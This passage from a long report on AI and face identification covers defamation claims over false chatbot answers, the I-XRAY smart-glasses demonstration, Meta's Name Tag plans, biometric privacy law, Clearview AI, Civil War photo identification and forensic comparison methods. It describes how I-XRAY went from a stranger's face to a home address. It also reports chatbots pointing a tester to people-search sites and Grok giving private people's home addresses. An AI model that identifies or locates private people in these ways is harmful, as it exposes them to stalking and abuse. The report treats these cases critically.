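A related American ruling suggests that the protection may be shrinking. In *Bouck*, a case about social media advertisements, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform could become a creator of unlawful content through its generative AI tools. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came at an early stage, does not bind other courts and may not survive an appeal.

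Section 230 could still protect people who repeat the assistant's answer. At common law, someone who repeats a libel is as liable as its author. But the statute covers users as well as companies, and some courts have applied it to people who repost others' words online. If the shopkeeper shares the answer with a neighborhood group, Roe might be able to sue the company but not the shopkeeper, even though the shopkeeper did more to spread it.

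### What changes after a complaint

Once a company has been told about an error, it is much harder for it to deny that it knew. Starbuck sent written notices to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and every statement he is suing over came after them. Adams treated this as possible evidence of actual malice, though she had not seen the notices and did not know which statements they mentioned.

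Keene says that he complained three times, starting in May 2025, and that Google privately apologized for an unknown error. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026. The later ones instead called him a drug "kingpin" and a gun dealer, and he did go to prison on a drug charge. Even if Google knew that he was not a murderer, it might not have known that these statements were false.

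PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search in February 2026 returned much the same accusations as one in January, although the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning in between.

Companies can reasonably answer that they have no stored sentence to delete. A model writes each reply anew, so the same falsehood can come back in different words. Blocking a name is possible but crude. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped responding whenever an answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery case he had helped expose. The block prevented the false statement, but also true ones, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood.

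Photographs allow a more precise remedy. If Jane Roe reports that she is not the woman with the perfume, the company can store a digital fingerprint of that picture and stop its assistant from naming anyone in copies of it. The fingerprint would not match a different frame from the same video. More broadly, the company could stop the assistant from identifying Roe by her face in any picture, while still letting it answer questions about her in text.

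A real thief can also take advantage of a duty to act on complaints, because a company will often find it cheaper to drop a name than to investigate. This objection is serious for newspaper articles but matters less here, because an assistant that stops naming the woman in the shop removes no evidence, and the shopkeeper can still give the video to the police.

### Harm outside defamation law

Truth is a defense to defamation. If the woman in the picture is Jane Roe and she did take the perfume, she has no defamation claim, even if strangers then threaten her at home. She also has no defamation claim if an assistant correctly names her in an innocent picture and the user is a violent former husband. Only privacy law or the assistant's own rules could protect her from a correct identification.

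Defamation law also doesn't cover wrong names that do no harm to anyone's reputation. When Grok credited an invented man with disarming a gunman at Bondi Beach, the man who did it lost recognition, but nobody had written anything shameful about him. A family that labels a grandmother's portrait with her sister's name has a false record but nobody to sue. Some American states recognize a claim for placing someone in a false light, which does not require damage to reputation, but the falsehood must still be highly offensive. European data protection law goes further by requiring companies to keep personal information accurate, though it generally covers only living people.

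Even a good claim may succeed too late to help. Barhoum and Zaimi waited more than a year for a settlement, and Vince won his appeal three years after the article appeared. Both cases were against established newspapers, which claimants could find and sue. Most of the people who named Tripathi were anonymous, and each had posted only a sentence or two.

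## Smart glasses and face search engines that name strangers

If a stranger correctly identifies someone, that person has no defamation claim and may never find out. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that identifying strangers takes little equipment. They linked Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses to a face search engine and a language model, called the system I-XRAY, and tried it on people around Harvard and Boston.

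One of those people was Kashif Hoda, who was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man claimed to recognize him and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask how the man knew him. WBUR (2025) reports that he learned how a month later from a viral video.

### How I-XRAY got from a face to an address

The glasses cost a few hundred dollars, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024), and the students concentrated on the software. Their program took faces from the glasses' video and submitted them to PimEyes, a public face search engine, which returned web pages showing similar faces. The program then used a language model to find the name that went with the face on those pages, and looked up that name in public databases. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes the sequence, from face to name to phone number and home address,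 as automatic.

The language model had to pick out a name from text, which used to take a person some time, but it did not have to recognize anybody. An assistant that refuses every question about who is in a picture could therefore still do this step, since it would receive only some web pages and a question about whose name they have in common.

The students identified dozens of people in their demonstration video. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) recounts that in several cases the students confirmed the details by talking to the person. This is good evidence that those names were right, but a demonstration mostly shows successes, so it doesn't establish how often I-XRAY found nobody or the wrong person. I-XRAY should do badly on people with few photographs online.

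Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release the tool. Instead, according to Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, they published a guide to removing oneself from the databases the tool used. A stalker therefore could not simply download the code, though anyone with some programming skill could assemble the same parts. The guide helps people who read it and have the patience to contact each database.

When 404 Media asked Meta for comment, a spokesperson replied by asking whether PimEyes would work with any camera (Slashdot, *Meta to Add Facial Recognition to Glasses After All*). It would, but people notice a phone pointed at their face, while the glasses look like ordinary glasses. The glasses have a light that turns on during recording, though some owners have physically disabled it, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Even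 a working light shows only that the camera is on, not that software is looking up a bystander's name.

PimEyes tells customers to search only for their own faces, but the students used it to search for strangers anyway. A face search company could enforce such a rule by asking each customer for a live selfie and checking that it matches the uploaded picture. Phones already do this kind of one-to-one comparison well.

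### Meta's plans for Name Tag

Meta's Facebook used to suggest names for people in uploaded photographs, but it shut down this face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*.

In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag for its smart glasses. MacRumors (2026) summarizes the two versions under discussion. One would recognize people the wearer knows through a Meta platform. The other would also recognize strangers who have a public account on a service such as Instagram. Neither would let users look up just anyone. Meta said it was still considering its options and would be thoughtful "if and before we roll anything out".

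The planned timing of Meta's Name Tag launch drew as much criticism as the feature itself. An internal document proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other things. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reports that Meta also intended to introduce Name Tag at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone else. Blind users have a claim to a tool that identifies people they know, but that doesn't justify a version that names strangers.

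EPIC (2026), a privacy research center in Washington, asked federal and state regulators to keep the feature off the market. More than 70 organizations urged Meta to drop it, calling it a "dangerous and reckless product" in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes Meta's reply that competitors offered this kind of product but "we do not".

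On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that the software was already in the phone app that runs the glasses, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. Customers could not use the software. The digital rights group EFF examined the app and confirmed that the code would convert each face in view into 2,048 numbers and use them to check for a match among faces stored on the user's phone. Another researcher added a face to the app's database by hand, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

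Meta removed the code the next day and denied that the report was the reason, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that Meta had said the software "does not exist". But its parts had been in the app since January, and they worked and could store the faces of people they did not recognize. Meta may have meant that no such product was on sale, since a company can write code without deciding to release it.

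EFF noted after the removal that Meta would not tell WIRED whether Name Tag will return. As far as is publicly known, Meta has not launched it since. A Meta patent from August described a system that would recognize people's faces and assemble a video of the wearer's evening. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) gives the example of a dinner party. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence of a launch.

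The narrower version of Name Tag would prevent most of what I-XRAY did, since Hoda presumably had no connection to the students. It would still recognize a former partner who never removed the connection, or a colleague who accepted a request out of politeness. The broader version is much closer to I-XRAY. Someone with a public Instagram account for her pottery has agreed to let strangers see her work, and perhaps her face, but she may not expect strangers on a bus to use her face to find the account.

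### What can follow from a correct name

Someone who learns a stranger's name can use it to find other records about them. Justin Sherman, a scholar at EPIC, explains in *Dear Chatbots* (2026) that people-search companies gather public records and sell home addresses for a few dollars, and that abusers have used them for decades to find and attack people. A buyer needs the person's name and often an approximate age. A man who has watched a woman on a train can guess her age, so he mainly needs her name.

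Sherman asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" All four refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find one. Gemini named four people-search sites and suggested property tax records. ChatGPT at first described only the kinds of places to look, but listed ten companies when he asked for them.

His question named nobody, so the test does not show what the four models would do with a real person's name. The magazine Futurism had already tried that with Grok, entering the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least ten of them and work addresses for four more. The sample was small and these models are now old, but a three-in-ten chance of getting the right home address would be enough for a stalker looking for one person. If he has the wrong name, he may go to someone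 else's home.

A person in hiding faces a slightly different danger, because the man looking for her already knows her name. She may have changed her name, phone number and town, but her face is still recognizable. If her new employer posts a picture of the staff, a face search on an old photograph could lead him to the workplace. To protect her from this, an assistant would have to refuse to find other pictures of the same face or say where they came from, as well as refusing to give names.

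Governments can punish people after identifying them correctly. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest online, worked out who he was and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to give notice of the demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The official records did not mention face recognition, but the European court accepted that police had used it, since they had no other plausible way of finding him so fast.

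A business can do something similar. In 2022 security guards at Radio City Music Hall in New York turned away a lawyer who had come with her daughter's Girl Scout troop to see the Christmas show. The venue's face recognition system had correctly identified her. Her firm was suing a restaurant under the same ownership, and the owner had barred all the firm's lawyers, even those like her who were not working on the case.

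A correct match can also bring back something a person has tried to leave behind. An American software engineer who searched for her own face on PimEyes in 2022 found explicit pictures from when she was 19, which she said someone had coerced her into making. Anyone with a photograph of her could have found them too.

The broadest objection is that people would lose the anonymity they ordinarily have among strangers. ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces* quotes a 2021 warning from two European data protection bodies that remote identification would bring "the end of anonymity" in public places. With glasses like these, any passer-by could identify a woman leaving an addiction clinic, while she would know nothing about them. A defender of the glasses could correctly reply that nobody has ever had a right to go unrecognized in the street, where a neighbor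 may always walk past. But a neighbor is only one person, and the woman will usually recognize the neighbor too.

Many people seem to share the worry. In a January 2026 survey of 2,128 French adults, described in CNIL's *Smart glasses*, 67% thought smart glasses posed a risk to privacy, though the question was about the glasses in general, not about naming people. Collins reports that Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, so many buyers either disagree or accept the risk.

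### When a correct name helps

By a common estimate, about one person in fifty has prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty recognizing faces. Some fail to recognize their own children out of context. Many other people forget the names of acquaintances. The small album of consenting friends and relatives suggested earlier for blind users would help both groups, and neither group needs the names of strangers.

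Exposing impostors does require searching strangers' faces. Romance scammers often use someone else's photographs, and a victim who searches for the face may find it on the page of a dentist in another country. But she mainly needs to know that the pictures appear elsewhere under a different name. An assistant could tell her that without giving the name, which would warn her not to send money and protect the dentist from angry messages.

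The case for naming people is stronger when the search is for someone missing. In 2018 police in Delhi announced that a four-day trial had matched nearly 3,000 missing children to children living in care homes. Later that year the police told a court that the system was accurate only 2% of the time. Both could be true, since a system that is usually wrong can still find many children if staff check each result, but at 2% accuracy they would have a great many wrong matches to check.

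Missing adults are a harder case because some of them left on purpose. A violent husband can upload his wife's picture and describe her as missing, and an assistant talking to him can't ask her what she wants. A safer service would send any match to the police or a charity, who could ask her and tell her family only that she is alive.

Correctly naming a stranger can also help clear an innocent person. Prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man, with vehicular homicide because they believed he had been driving in a crash that killed his friend. A passer-by had pulled Conlyn out of the passenger seat, but nobody knew who the passer-by was. Conlyn's lawyer ran a picture of the man from police body-camera video through Clearview AI, a face search engine built mainly for the police. The search found the man, he confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the case. The witness could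 say for himself whether he had been there, so the lawyer did not have to rely on the resemblance.

### What the laws cover

Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that governments should punish misuse under existing laws and pass a general federal privacy law instead of restricting the glasses. This would leave the useful applications alone, but it depends on somebody noticing the misuse. Hoda learned what had happened only because the students published a video.

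Some places have banned the glasses outright. New York banned them in all 1,240 of its courts, according to *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026). Such a ban is practical in a building with guards at the door, but much less so on a train.

Four sets of rules deal with faces more directly.

| Law | What it restricts | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 (European Union) | Processing biometric data to identify a particular person | Data protection authorities; individuals can sue for compensation | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
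| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois) | Obtaining a scan of face geometry without written notice and a written release | Anyone whose face a company scanned | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for reckless or intentional violations, or actual damages if higher |
| Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (Texas) | Capturing a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose without notice and consent | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
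| AI Act, Article 5 (European Union) | Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping; live identification in public for law enforcement | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Companies have feared the Illinois law most because ordinary people can sue under it without showing harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over its former feature that suggested names for people in photos. Since August 2024, each person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly scans their face in the same way. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, but in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years.

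### An assistant that stores no face template

A face recognition system usually stores a template for each person in its gallery. A multimodal assistant that names someone from memory instead turns the whole picture into numbers and uses them to write an answer, and it need not keep any record of the face. These laws vary in how far they apply to such an assistant.

Under the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when specific technical processing of someone's physical features allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 forbids using that data to identify the person unless an exception applies, such as their explicit consent. Using data counts as processing, so the ban applies even if a company deletes the data a second later.

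Whether Article 9 of the GDPR applies also depends on the purpose. An assistant asked to describe a woman's coat has no reason to identify her. If the user asks who she is and the assistant works it out from her face, the purpose is to identify her, and the user cannot consent on her behalf. Article 9 therefore probably covers the second request, though a company might argue that its model never isolates her face. If the assistant reads her name tag instead, Article 9 should not apply, but her name is still personal data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

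The claim that the assistant stores nothing may itself be false. CLIP could name celebrities from their faces because training had left some link between names and faces in the model, although nobody could point to a template for any one celebrity's face. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

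The GDPR exempts purely personal activities. In an October 2026 statement on smart glasses, reposted by Europrivacy (2026), the EDPB said that filming one's family or friends is exempt, for example, but sharing a video on a public account is not. A wearer who privately looks up a stranger falls between these two examples. The exemption would not help the manufacturer or the company behind the app, because the EDPB said neither can pass its own duties on to users.

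The test in Illinois law is whether a company "collected", "captured" or otherwise obtained a scan of face geometry, and its wording does not require the company to have kept the scan. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a man without a Facebook account whose face Facebook had scanned in friends' photographs. The software had turned each face into numbers, compared them with users' templates and discarded them. The court held that the numbers were not a biometric identifier because they could not identify him.

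That reasoning would help a company whose assistant fails to recognize someone, but it would help less if the assistant correctly answers "This is Jane Roe", because the numbers it computed were evidently enough to identify her. The company would do better to argue that its model measured a picture, not the geometry of a face. Bao and colleagues' test with swapped faces partly supports this, because several models named a famous person from the scene alone.

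Keeping the data on the user's own phone, as the code for Name Tag did, may also weaken an Illinois claim. An Illinois appeals court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that Apple did not possess or collect the face and fingerprint data that customers stored on their own devices. But those customers had chosen to scan themselves, and a court could treat a stranger differently because she did not choose to have her face data stored on someone else's phone.

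Texas law refers to a "record" of face geometry, a word that applies less clearly than "scan" to an assistant that stores nothing. Amendments in force since January 2026 clarify that a company may not infer a person's consent from a picture on the internet unless that person made it public. They also exempt much of the work of developing AI systems, but not a system that someone uses to identify a specific individual. A company could therefore train a model on photographs of Texans without breaking this law, but risk violating it when the model starts naming them.

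The AI Act's two bans are narrower than they sound. The ban on untargeted scraping applies to creating or expanding a face recognition database, so PimEyes and Clearview are the obvious targets. A general assistant also learned from captioned pictures scraped from the web, but it is doubtful that a trained model counts as a "database". The ban also does not clearly stop a company from searching a database it has already finished building, although a face search engine that never adds pictures will slowly get worse.

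The EU AI Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists the exceptions: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and identifying suspects in certain crimes. A police officer in Paris who wore glasses that named everyone on the street would need to qualify for one of these exceptions. A private person doing the same would not break this rule, but would have to consider the GDPR instead.

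### What happened to Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, falls under all of these definitions. It copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites, made a template of each face, called a faceprint, and sold searches, mainly to police. Clearview argued that the photographs were already public. An Illinois judge said in 2021 that collecting public photographs may be protected speech, but that the state can still require consent before a company turns them into faceprints. European regulators similarly found that people who post a picture of themselves have not made their biometric data public.

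Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed its order to stop, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, but they are hard to collect from a company with no office in Europe. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and the Dutch regulator responded by investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

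Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that British data protection law didn't cover the company because its customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back.

American settlements changed what Clearview does more than the European fines did. In 2022 it settled an Illinois suit by the ACLU and agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The nationwide ban kept the largest known gallery of faces away from the general public, but it didn't cover PimEyes.

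A separate class action sought money for people Clearview had scanned without permission. If the company had scanned one in ten of Illinois's 12.5 million residents, damages at the lowest rate would have been about $1.25 billion, more than five times what it was worth and more than it could have paid. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that instead gave the people in the database a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the time, so they would get more money if its business grew. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because the settlement did not stop the company from collecting faces.

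## How historians and forensic examiners identify people in photographs

Using face recognition to identify American Civil War soldiers in portraits avoids most of the privacy concerns about Clearview, because the soldiers are long dead. People who identify them can also publish their reasons for others to check. About 4 million portraits survive from the war, and at least 80% are unidentified. In 2018 Kurt Luther, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, and his colleagues launched Civil War Photo Sleuth, a free website where volunteers try to identify the people in these portraits. It now holds more than 60,000 images.

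### From a uniform to a name

Mohanty, Thames and colleagues (2020), in *Photo Sleuth*, describe how a volunteer uses the site:

1. She uploads the portrait and tags what she can see, such as a dark coat or a hunting horn on the hat. She also records any writing on it and the photographer's name and town.
2. The site turns her tags into filters on military service records. A dark coat suggests the Union army, and a horn suggests the infantry.
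3. Face recognition software ranks the remaining soldiers by resemblance and drops any that score below 0.50.
4. She compares the likeliest candidates with her portrait, with their service records in view. The site hides the similarity scores so that they don't sway her.
5. She decides whether to attach a name. The software never does this by itself, although users often ask for it.

If a researcher tags the uniform in a photograph before she sees any candidates, a striking likeness can't bias her reading of the rank on a blurred shoulder strap.

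The researchers tested the software on 25 soldiers whose names they knew. With no tags, it ranked the right man first for 19 of them and missed four entirely. An average search returned 389 portraits, and tags for army and rank cut that to 81. The tags also moved John Singleton Mosby, a Confederate officer, from 148th place to 12th. But filtering depends on good records, and it removed General Joseph E. Johnston from the results of his own search because the site lacked part of his service history.

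A collector named David Morin nearly missed a correct match. He had bought a portrait of a Union officer by a New Hampshire photographer, and the site's top result was William H. Baldwin, who had served in a New York regiment. Morin doubted the match until he learned that Baldwin grew up in New Hampshire. If he had filtered for New Hampshire regiments, he would never have seen Baldwin. Months later, one of the researchers noticed another copy of the portrait at a collectors' event, with Baldwin's name written on the back in period handwriting.

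### How often the volunteers were wrong

In the site's first month, volunteers matched portraits to 88 soldiers already in its collection. An expert on the research team reviewed the matches and judged 13 (15%) to be wrong. The errors were concentrated where volunteers had the least evidence besides the face.

| What the volunteer had besides the face and uniform | Soldiers matched | Judged wrong |
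|---|---|---|
| An identical copy of the portrait that already had a name | 30 | 0 |
| A name written on the portrait, but no identical copy | 21 | 1 |
| Neither | 37 | 12 |

When the volunteers had neither a written name nor an identical copy to go on, they were wrong about a third of the time. A uniform provides evidence independent of the face, but that evidence is weak because thousands of men were second lieutenants. The error rate is based on the expert's judgments, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

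Some volunteers were already asking for second opinions on social media, so the team tested whether strangers could catch these mistakes. In *Second Opinion*, Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues (2019) matched each of five portraits with five candidates: another picture of the right man and the four most similar wrong men on the site. They paid 300 people online to compare one pair each. Of the 60 people who saw the right man, 52 accepted the match, but so did 138 of the 240 who saw a wrong man.

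Six people judged each pair, but averaging their answers still left 25 of 40 wrong candidates looking like matches. The researchers then gave each rejection four times the weight of an acceptance. This ruled out 30 of the 40 and kept the right man every time. They chose that weighting after seeing the answers, so it might work less well on new portraits.

Ten experienced researchers of Civil War photographs had also judged the candidates. Their picks always included the right man, but about one in six picks was wrong. After they saw the crowd's opinions, none of them changed a decision, yet on average they rated the task as easier than before. The feedback made them more comfortable but no more accurate, a milder form of the effect that the officers' praise had on Jennifer Thompson.

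### Why votes cannot verify a name

Civil War Photo Sleuth originally let users attach a name to a photo without giving a source or saying how sure they were. In *Making Civil War Photo Sleuth Identifications More Trustworthy*, Luther explains how a new system called DoubleCheck changed this. Users now vote twice, once on whether the faces match and once on whether all the evidence together shows the same person. The second vote ranges from a highly confident yes to a highly confident no.

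DoubleCheck also ranks sources. Inscriptions from the period and scholarly reference books count as highly trustworthy. Facial resemblance is in the middle group with auction houses, and word of mouth is near the bottom. The site marks a name as verified only if there is a highly trusted source for that portrait or for a verified portrait that matches it, no matter how many people vote for the name. This leaves a gap, because users can establish the match by agreeing on a facial resemblance.

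Even good sources can be wrong. One museum collection labeled an officer as Captain David Brown of the 17th Massachusetts Infantry, but a 1911 history of that regiment showed David Brown with a very different face. A portrait in the Maine State Archives matched the officer much better, and its ink inscription named him as Lieutenant James Brown of the 17th Maine. Someone had probably confused two Browns from two 17th regiments. Users found the mistake because they looked for other pictures of David Brown as well as pictures that resembled the officer.

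Fifteen people tried the old and new systems, and all preferred the new one. Two students who had picked wrong names on the old system switched to the right ones after seeing other users' votes. *DoubleCheck* (2023) reports that the new displays helped people assess names accurately even when the evidence conflicted. Neither account gives the whole site's error rate before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The gallery also keeps growing, which makes lookalikes easier to find, as Military Images magazine points out.

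The latest addition lets a user invite up to nine people to discuss candidates in private before anyone publishes a name. *SleuthTalk* (Yuan, Mohanty and Luther, 2026) reports a trial with six participants, who started nine projects and finished none. In one project, four of the six members voted for the same man in the final poll, although the group had earlier cast six "not sure" votes on him. The project's creator did not publish the name. The study didn't measure accuracy, but this case shows why a vote for the best candidate should not count as an identification, since people can agree on who looks most similar while doubting that he is the right man.

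### How forensic examiners compare faces

A forensic examiner usually starts with a picture from a crime scene and a picture of a suspect. The main American guidance comes from OSAC, a body run by NIST that develops forensic standards. Its guide describes face comparison as a manual process of identifying similarities and differences, and says specialists do not accept an overall impression of likeness as a method.

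Forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature, looking at details such as the shape of the ears, the hairline and any scars. Many follow a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner studies each picture separately to see which details are usable, compares the pictures, weighs the result, and passes the case to a second examiner to check.

Studying the poorer picture first is a useful precaution. Forensic Focus' *When No Conclusion Can Be A Conclusion* warns that people who see a scar in the better picture can mistake dead pixels or a shadow in the poorer one for the same scar. An examiner who has already noted that a cheek is too blurred to judge is less likely to see a scar there later.

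Forensic examiners have not agreed on a single scale for their conclusions. According to Forensic Focus, when the hairline and cheekbones match but no scar or tattoo is visible, the result is often "no conclusion but with similarities." An AI assistant that always supplies a name cannot report similarities without also identifying someone.

There is also disagreement about what the scale should measure. *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023) distinguishes scales that give the probability that two pictures show the same person from scales based on the likelihood ratio. To give that probability, an examiner has to judge how likely the suspect was to be the right person before anyone compared the faces. That depends on the rest of the case, which the examiner may know nothing about.

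### What a likelihood ratio of 500 means

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of one piece of evidence. For a face comparison, it is the probability of seeing this much resemblance if the two pictures show the same person, divided by the probability of seeing it if they show different people.

Suppose the man in the grey coat is one of 1,001 men who live near the shop, and police have no reason to suspect any one of them more than the others. Before anyone compares faces, the odds that he is Paul Harker are 1 to 1,000. An examiner then finds a resemblance. Because the still is blurred, this resemblance would turn up only half the time if the man is Harker, and once in 1,000 times if he is someone else. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500.

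Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives new odds of 1/1,000 × 500 = 1/2. Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one third, so even with such strong evidence, the man in the still is more likely to be someone else. The probability is this low because we would expect about one of the 1,000 other men to resemble the man in the still this closely by chance.

The odds against Harker are now 500 to 1 only if they were even to begin with, but a juror who hears "500 times more likely" may think they are 500 to 1 regardless.

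Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose Harker's phone was in the shop at the time. That is almost certain if he is the man in the still, and true of about one in 20 of the others. The ratio is therefore about 20, which raises the odds from 1:2 to 10:1, or about 91%. A second examiner who sees the same resemblance does not add another factor of 500, because both opinions rest on the same likeness.

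The starting odds must also describe the case before anyone looked at Harker's face. If police suspect him only because a search of 10 million photographs returned him, the odds start at about 1 to 10 million at best. A ratio of 500 then brings them only to 1 to 20,000.

The hardest part in practice is putting a number on the evidence, because examiners can seldom say how many men share a particular nose and hairline. A precise figure with no data behind it would make a guess look scientific, so many examiners use verbal categories instead. OSAC's standard on opinion categories requires practitioners who calculate a ratio to describe their statistical model as well as the category.

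### Combining an examiner with an algorithm

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) compared people and software on the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs. People rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person got a higher rating than a pair showing different people. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance 1.

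| Who compared the faces | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners with no training in faces | 0.76 |
| Super-recognizers, who have an unusual natural ability with faces | 0.83 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| The best of four algorithms | 0.96 |
| One examiner combined with the best algorithm | 1.00 |

The researchers combined the algorithm with an examiner by converting its scores to the examiner's rating scale and averaging the two. This was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings, probably because a person and a program tend to make mistakes on different pairs. The groups of people are harder to compare, since the specialists had three months and their usual tools while the students worked quickly in one session. A perfect median on 20 pairs also doesn't mean the combination never fails.

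Adding a face recognition program's score to an examiner's rating may help less when a face search produced the suspect. The search selected the suspect because the program scored the two faces as similar, so using that score again partly counts the same evidence twice. An examiner could use a different program for the second comparison, but both programs may well give the same lookalike a high score.

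In 2023 *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reported that super-recognizers scored 97% on a hard test with pairs of pictures, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. A face search instead requires people to choose from a list of lookalikes. On a test of that task, modeled on the work of passport officers who review candidates returned by software, the scores fell to 76%, 69% and 46%. The study included only seven super-recognizers, so it could not establish that they were better than the examiners.

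Forensic examiners and super-recognizers also express doubt differently. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognizers' answers clustered at the two ends, where confidence is highest. An examiner's "possibly the same" may therefore be more useful to a court than a super-recognizer's "yes", even if both are equally accurate.

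### Bellingcat's rules for naming people

Bellingcat is a collective of researchers who investigate wars and crimes using public material such as videos and social media posts. Its work resembles an AI assistant's more than a historian's does, because the people it names are often alive and may be accused of wrongdoing.

Several general rules in Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* apply to face search, though the document has no rule specifically about it. Staff may use AI tools in research, but a human employee must fully verify the results. Researchers may use information from an anonymous source only as a lead, which they must confirm by methods outsiders could repeat. A name from a face search engine deserves at least as much suspicion, since the engine doesn't show why it returned that person.

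Bellingcat makes accusations only when it has sound evidence, and it normally gives the accused a chance to reply. Offering that chance is courteous, and the reply can also be evidence. Robert Dillon's denial, for example, should have been treated as evidence.

Even when an identification is accurate, researchers must take care with private people who are identifiable in a picture, especially those who did not post it, and may blur faces or remove names. Under Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020), the group publishes information only if it serves both an investigation and the public interest, and considers whether publication could harm anyone. A bystander in a video of an air strike may be easy to name, but her name would rarely add anything to the investigation.

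Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) cites the Berkeley Protocol as one of the outside frameworks that shaped how the group handles such dilemmas. The protocol, a guide to online human rights investigations from the University of California, Berkeley, and the United Nations human rights office, tells investigators to work with several hypotheses at once without favoring any. For a photograph, that means considering from the start that the person shown could be a namesake, a lookalike or somebody nobody has thought of.

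### What an assistant could do for itself

Historians, examiners and investigators have developed similar habits, though not all of them follow every one. An assistant with web search could carry out part of each habit.

| Practice | What an assistant could do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence that does not depend on the face | Search for captioned copies of the picture; check a uniform or street sign against published records | Look at the back of a print; get a work schedule; ask a relative |
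| Look for contrary evidence | Search for namesakes, other portraits, and records that put the person elsewhere | Ask the person named for a reply |
| Use graded wording | Answer "possibly" or "no conclusion" | Test how often each phrase turns out to be right |
| Keep a record of reasons | List each source and what it supports | Decide whether disputed sources can be trusted |
| Get a second review | Repeat the comparison in a new chat without the suggested name | Judge the evidence independently, with the power to reject the name |

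An assistant may do some of this work better than a tired volunteer. One of the site's users believed he could compare any single pair of faces better than the software, but said "you just lose energy about it." An assistant can read the 80th service record as carefully as the first. It could also routinely look for reasons its best candidate is wrong, as the users who examined David Brown's portrait did.

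Graded wording is easy to produce, but it is useful only if the confidence it expresses matches how often the identifications are correct. The developer has to measure this on pictures of people whose identities are known.

Review is the hardest practice to automate. Starting a new chat removes the suggested name, but the same model has the same training and will probably mistake the same lookalike for the person in the photograph. A different company's model would be somewhat more independent, although it may have been trained on many of the same web pages. Neither model can telephone Harker's manager or be held accountable if the name is wrong.

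## How much evidence an assistant should have before it gives a name

Careful checking makes a wrong name less likely but cannot rule it out. The acceptable risk depends on what people would do with the name and whether anyone could repair the damage from a mistake. Known misidentifications differ widely on both points.

| Person named | Evidence for the name | Who relied on it | Could anyone undo the error? |
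|---|---|---|---|
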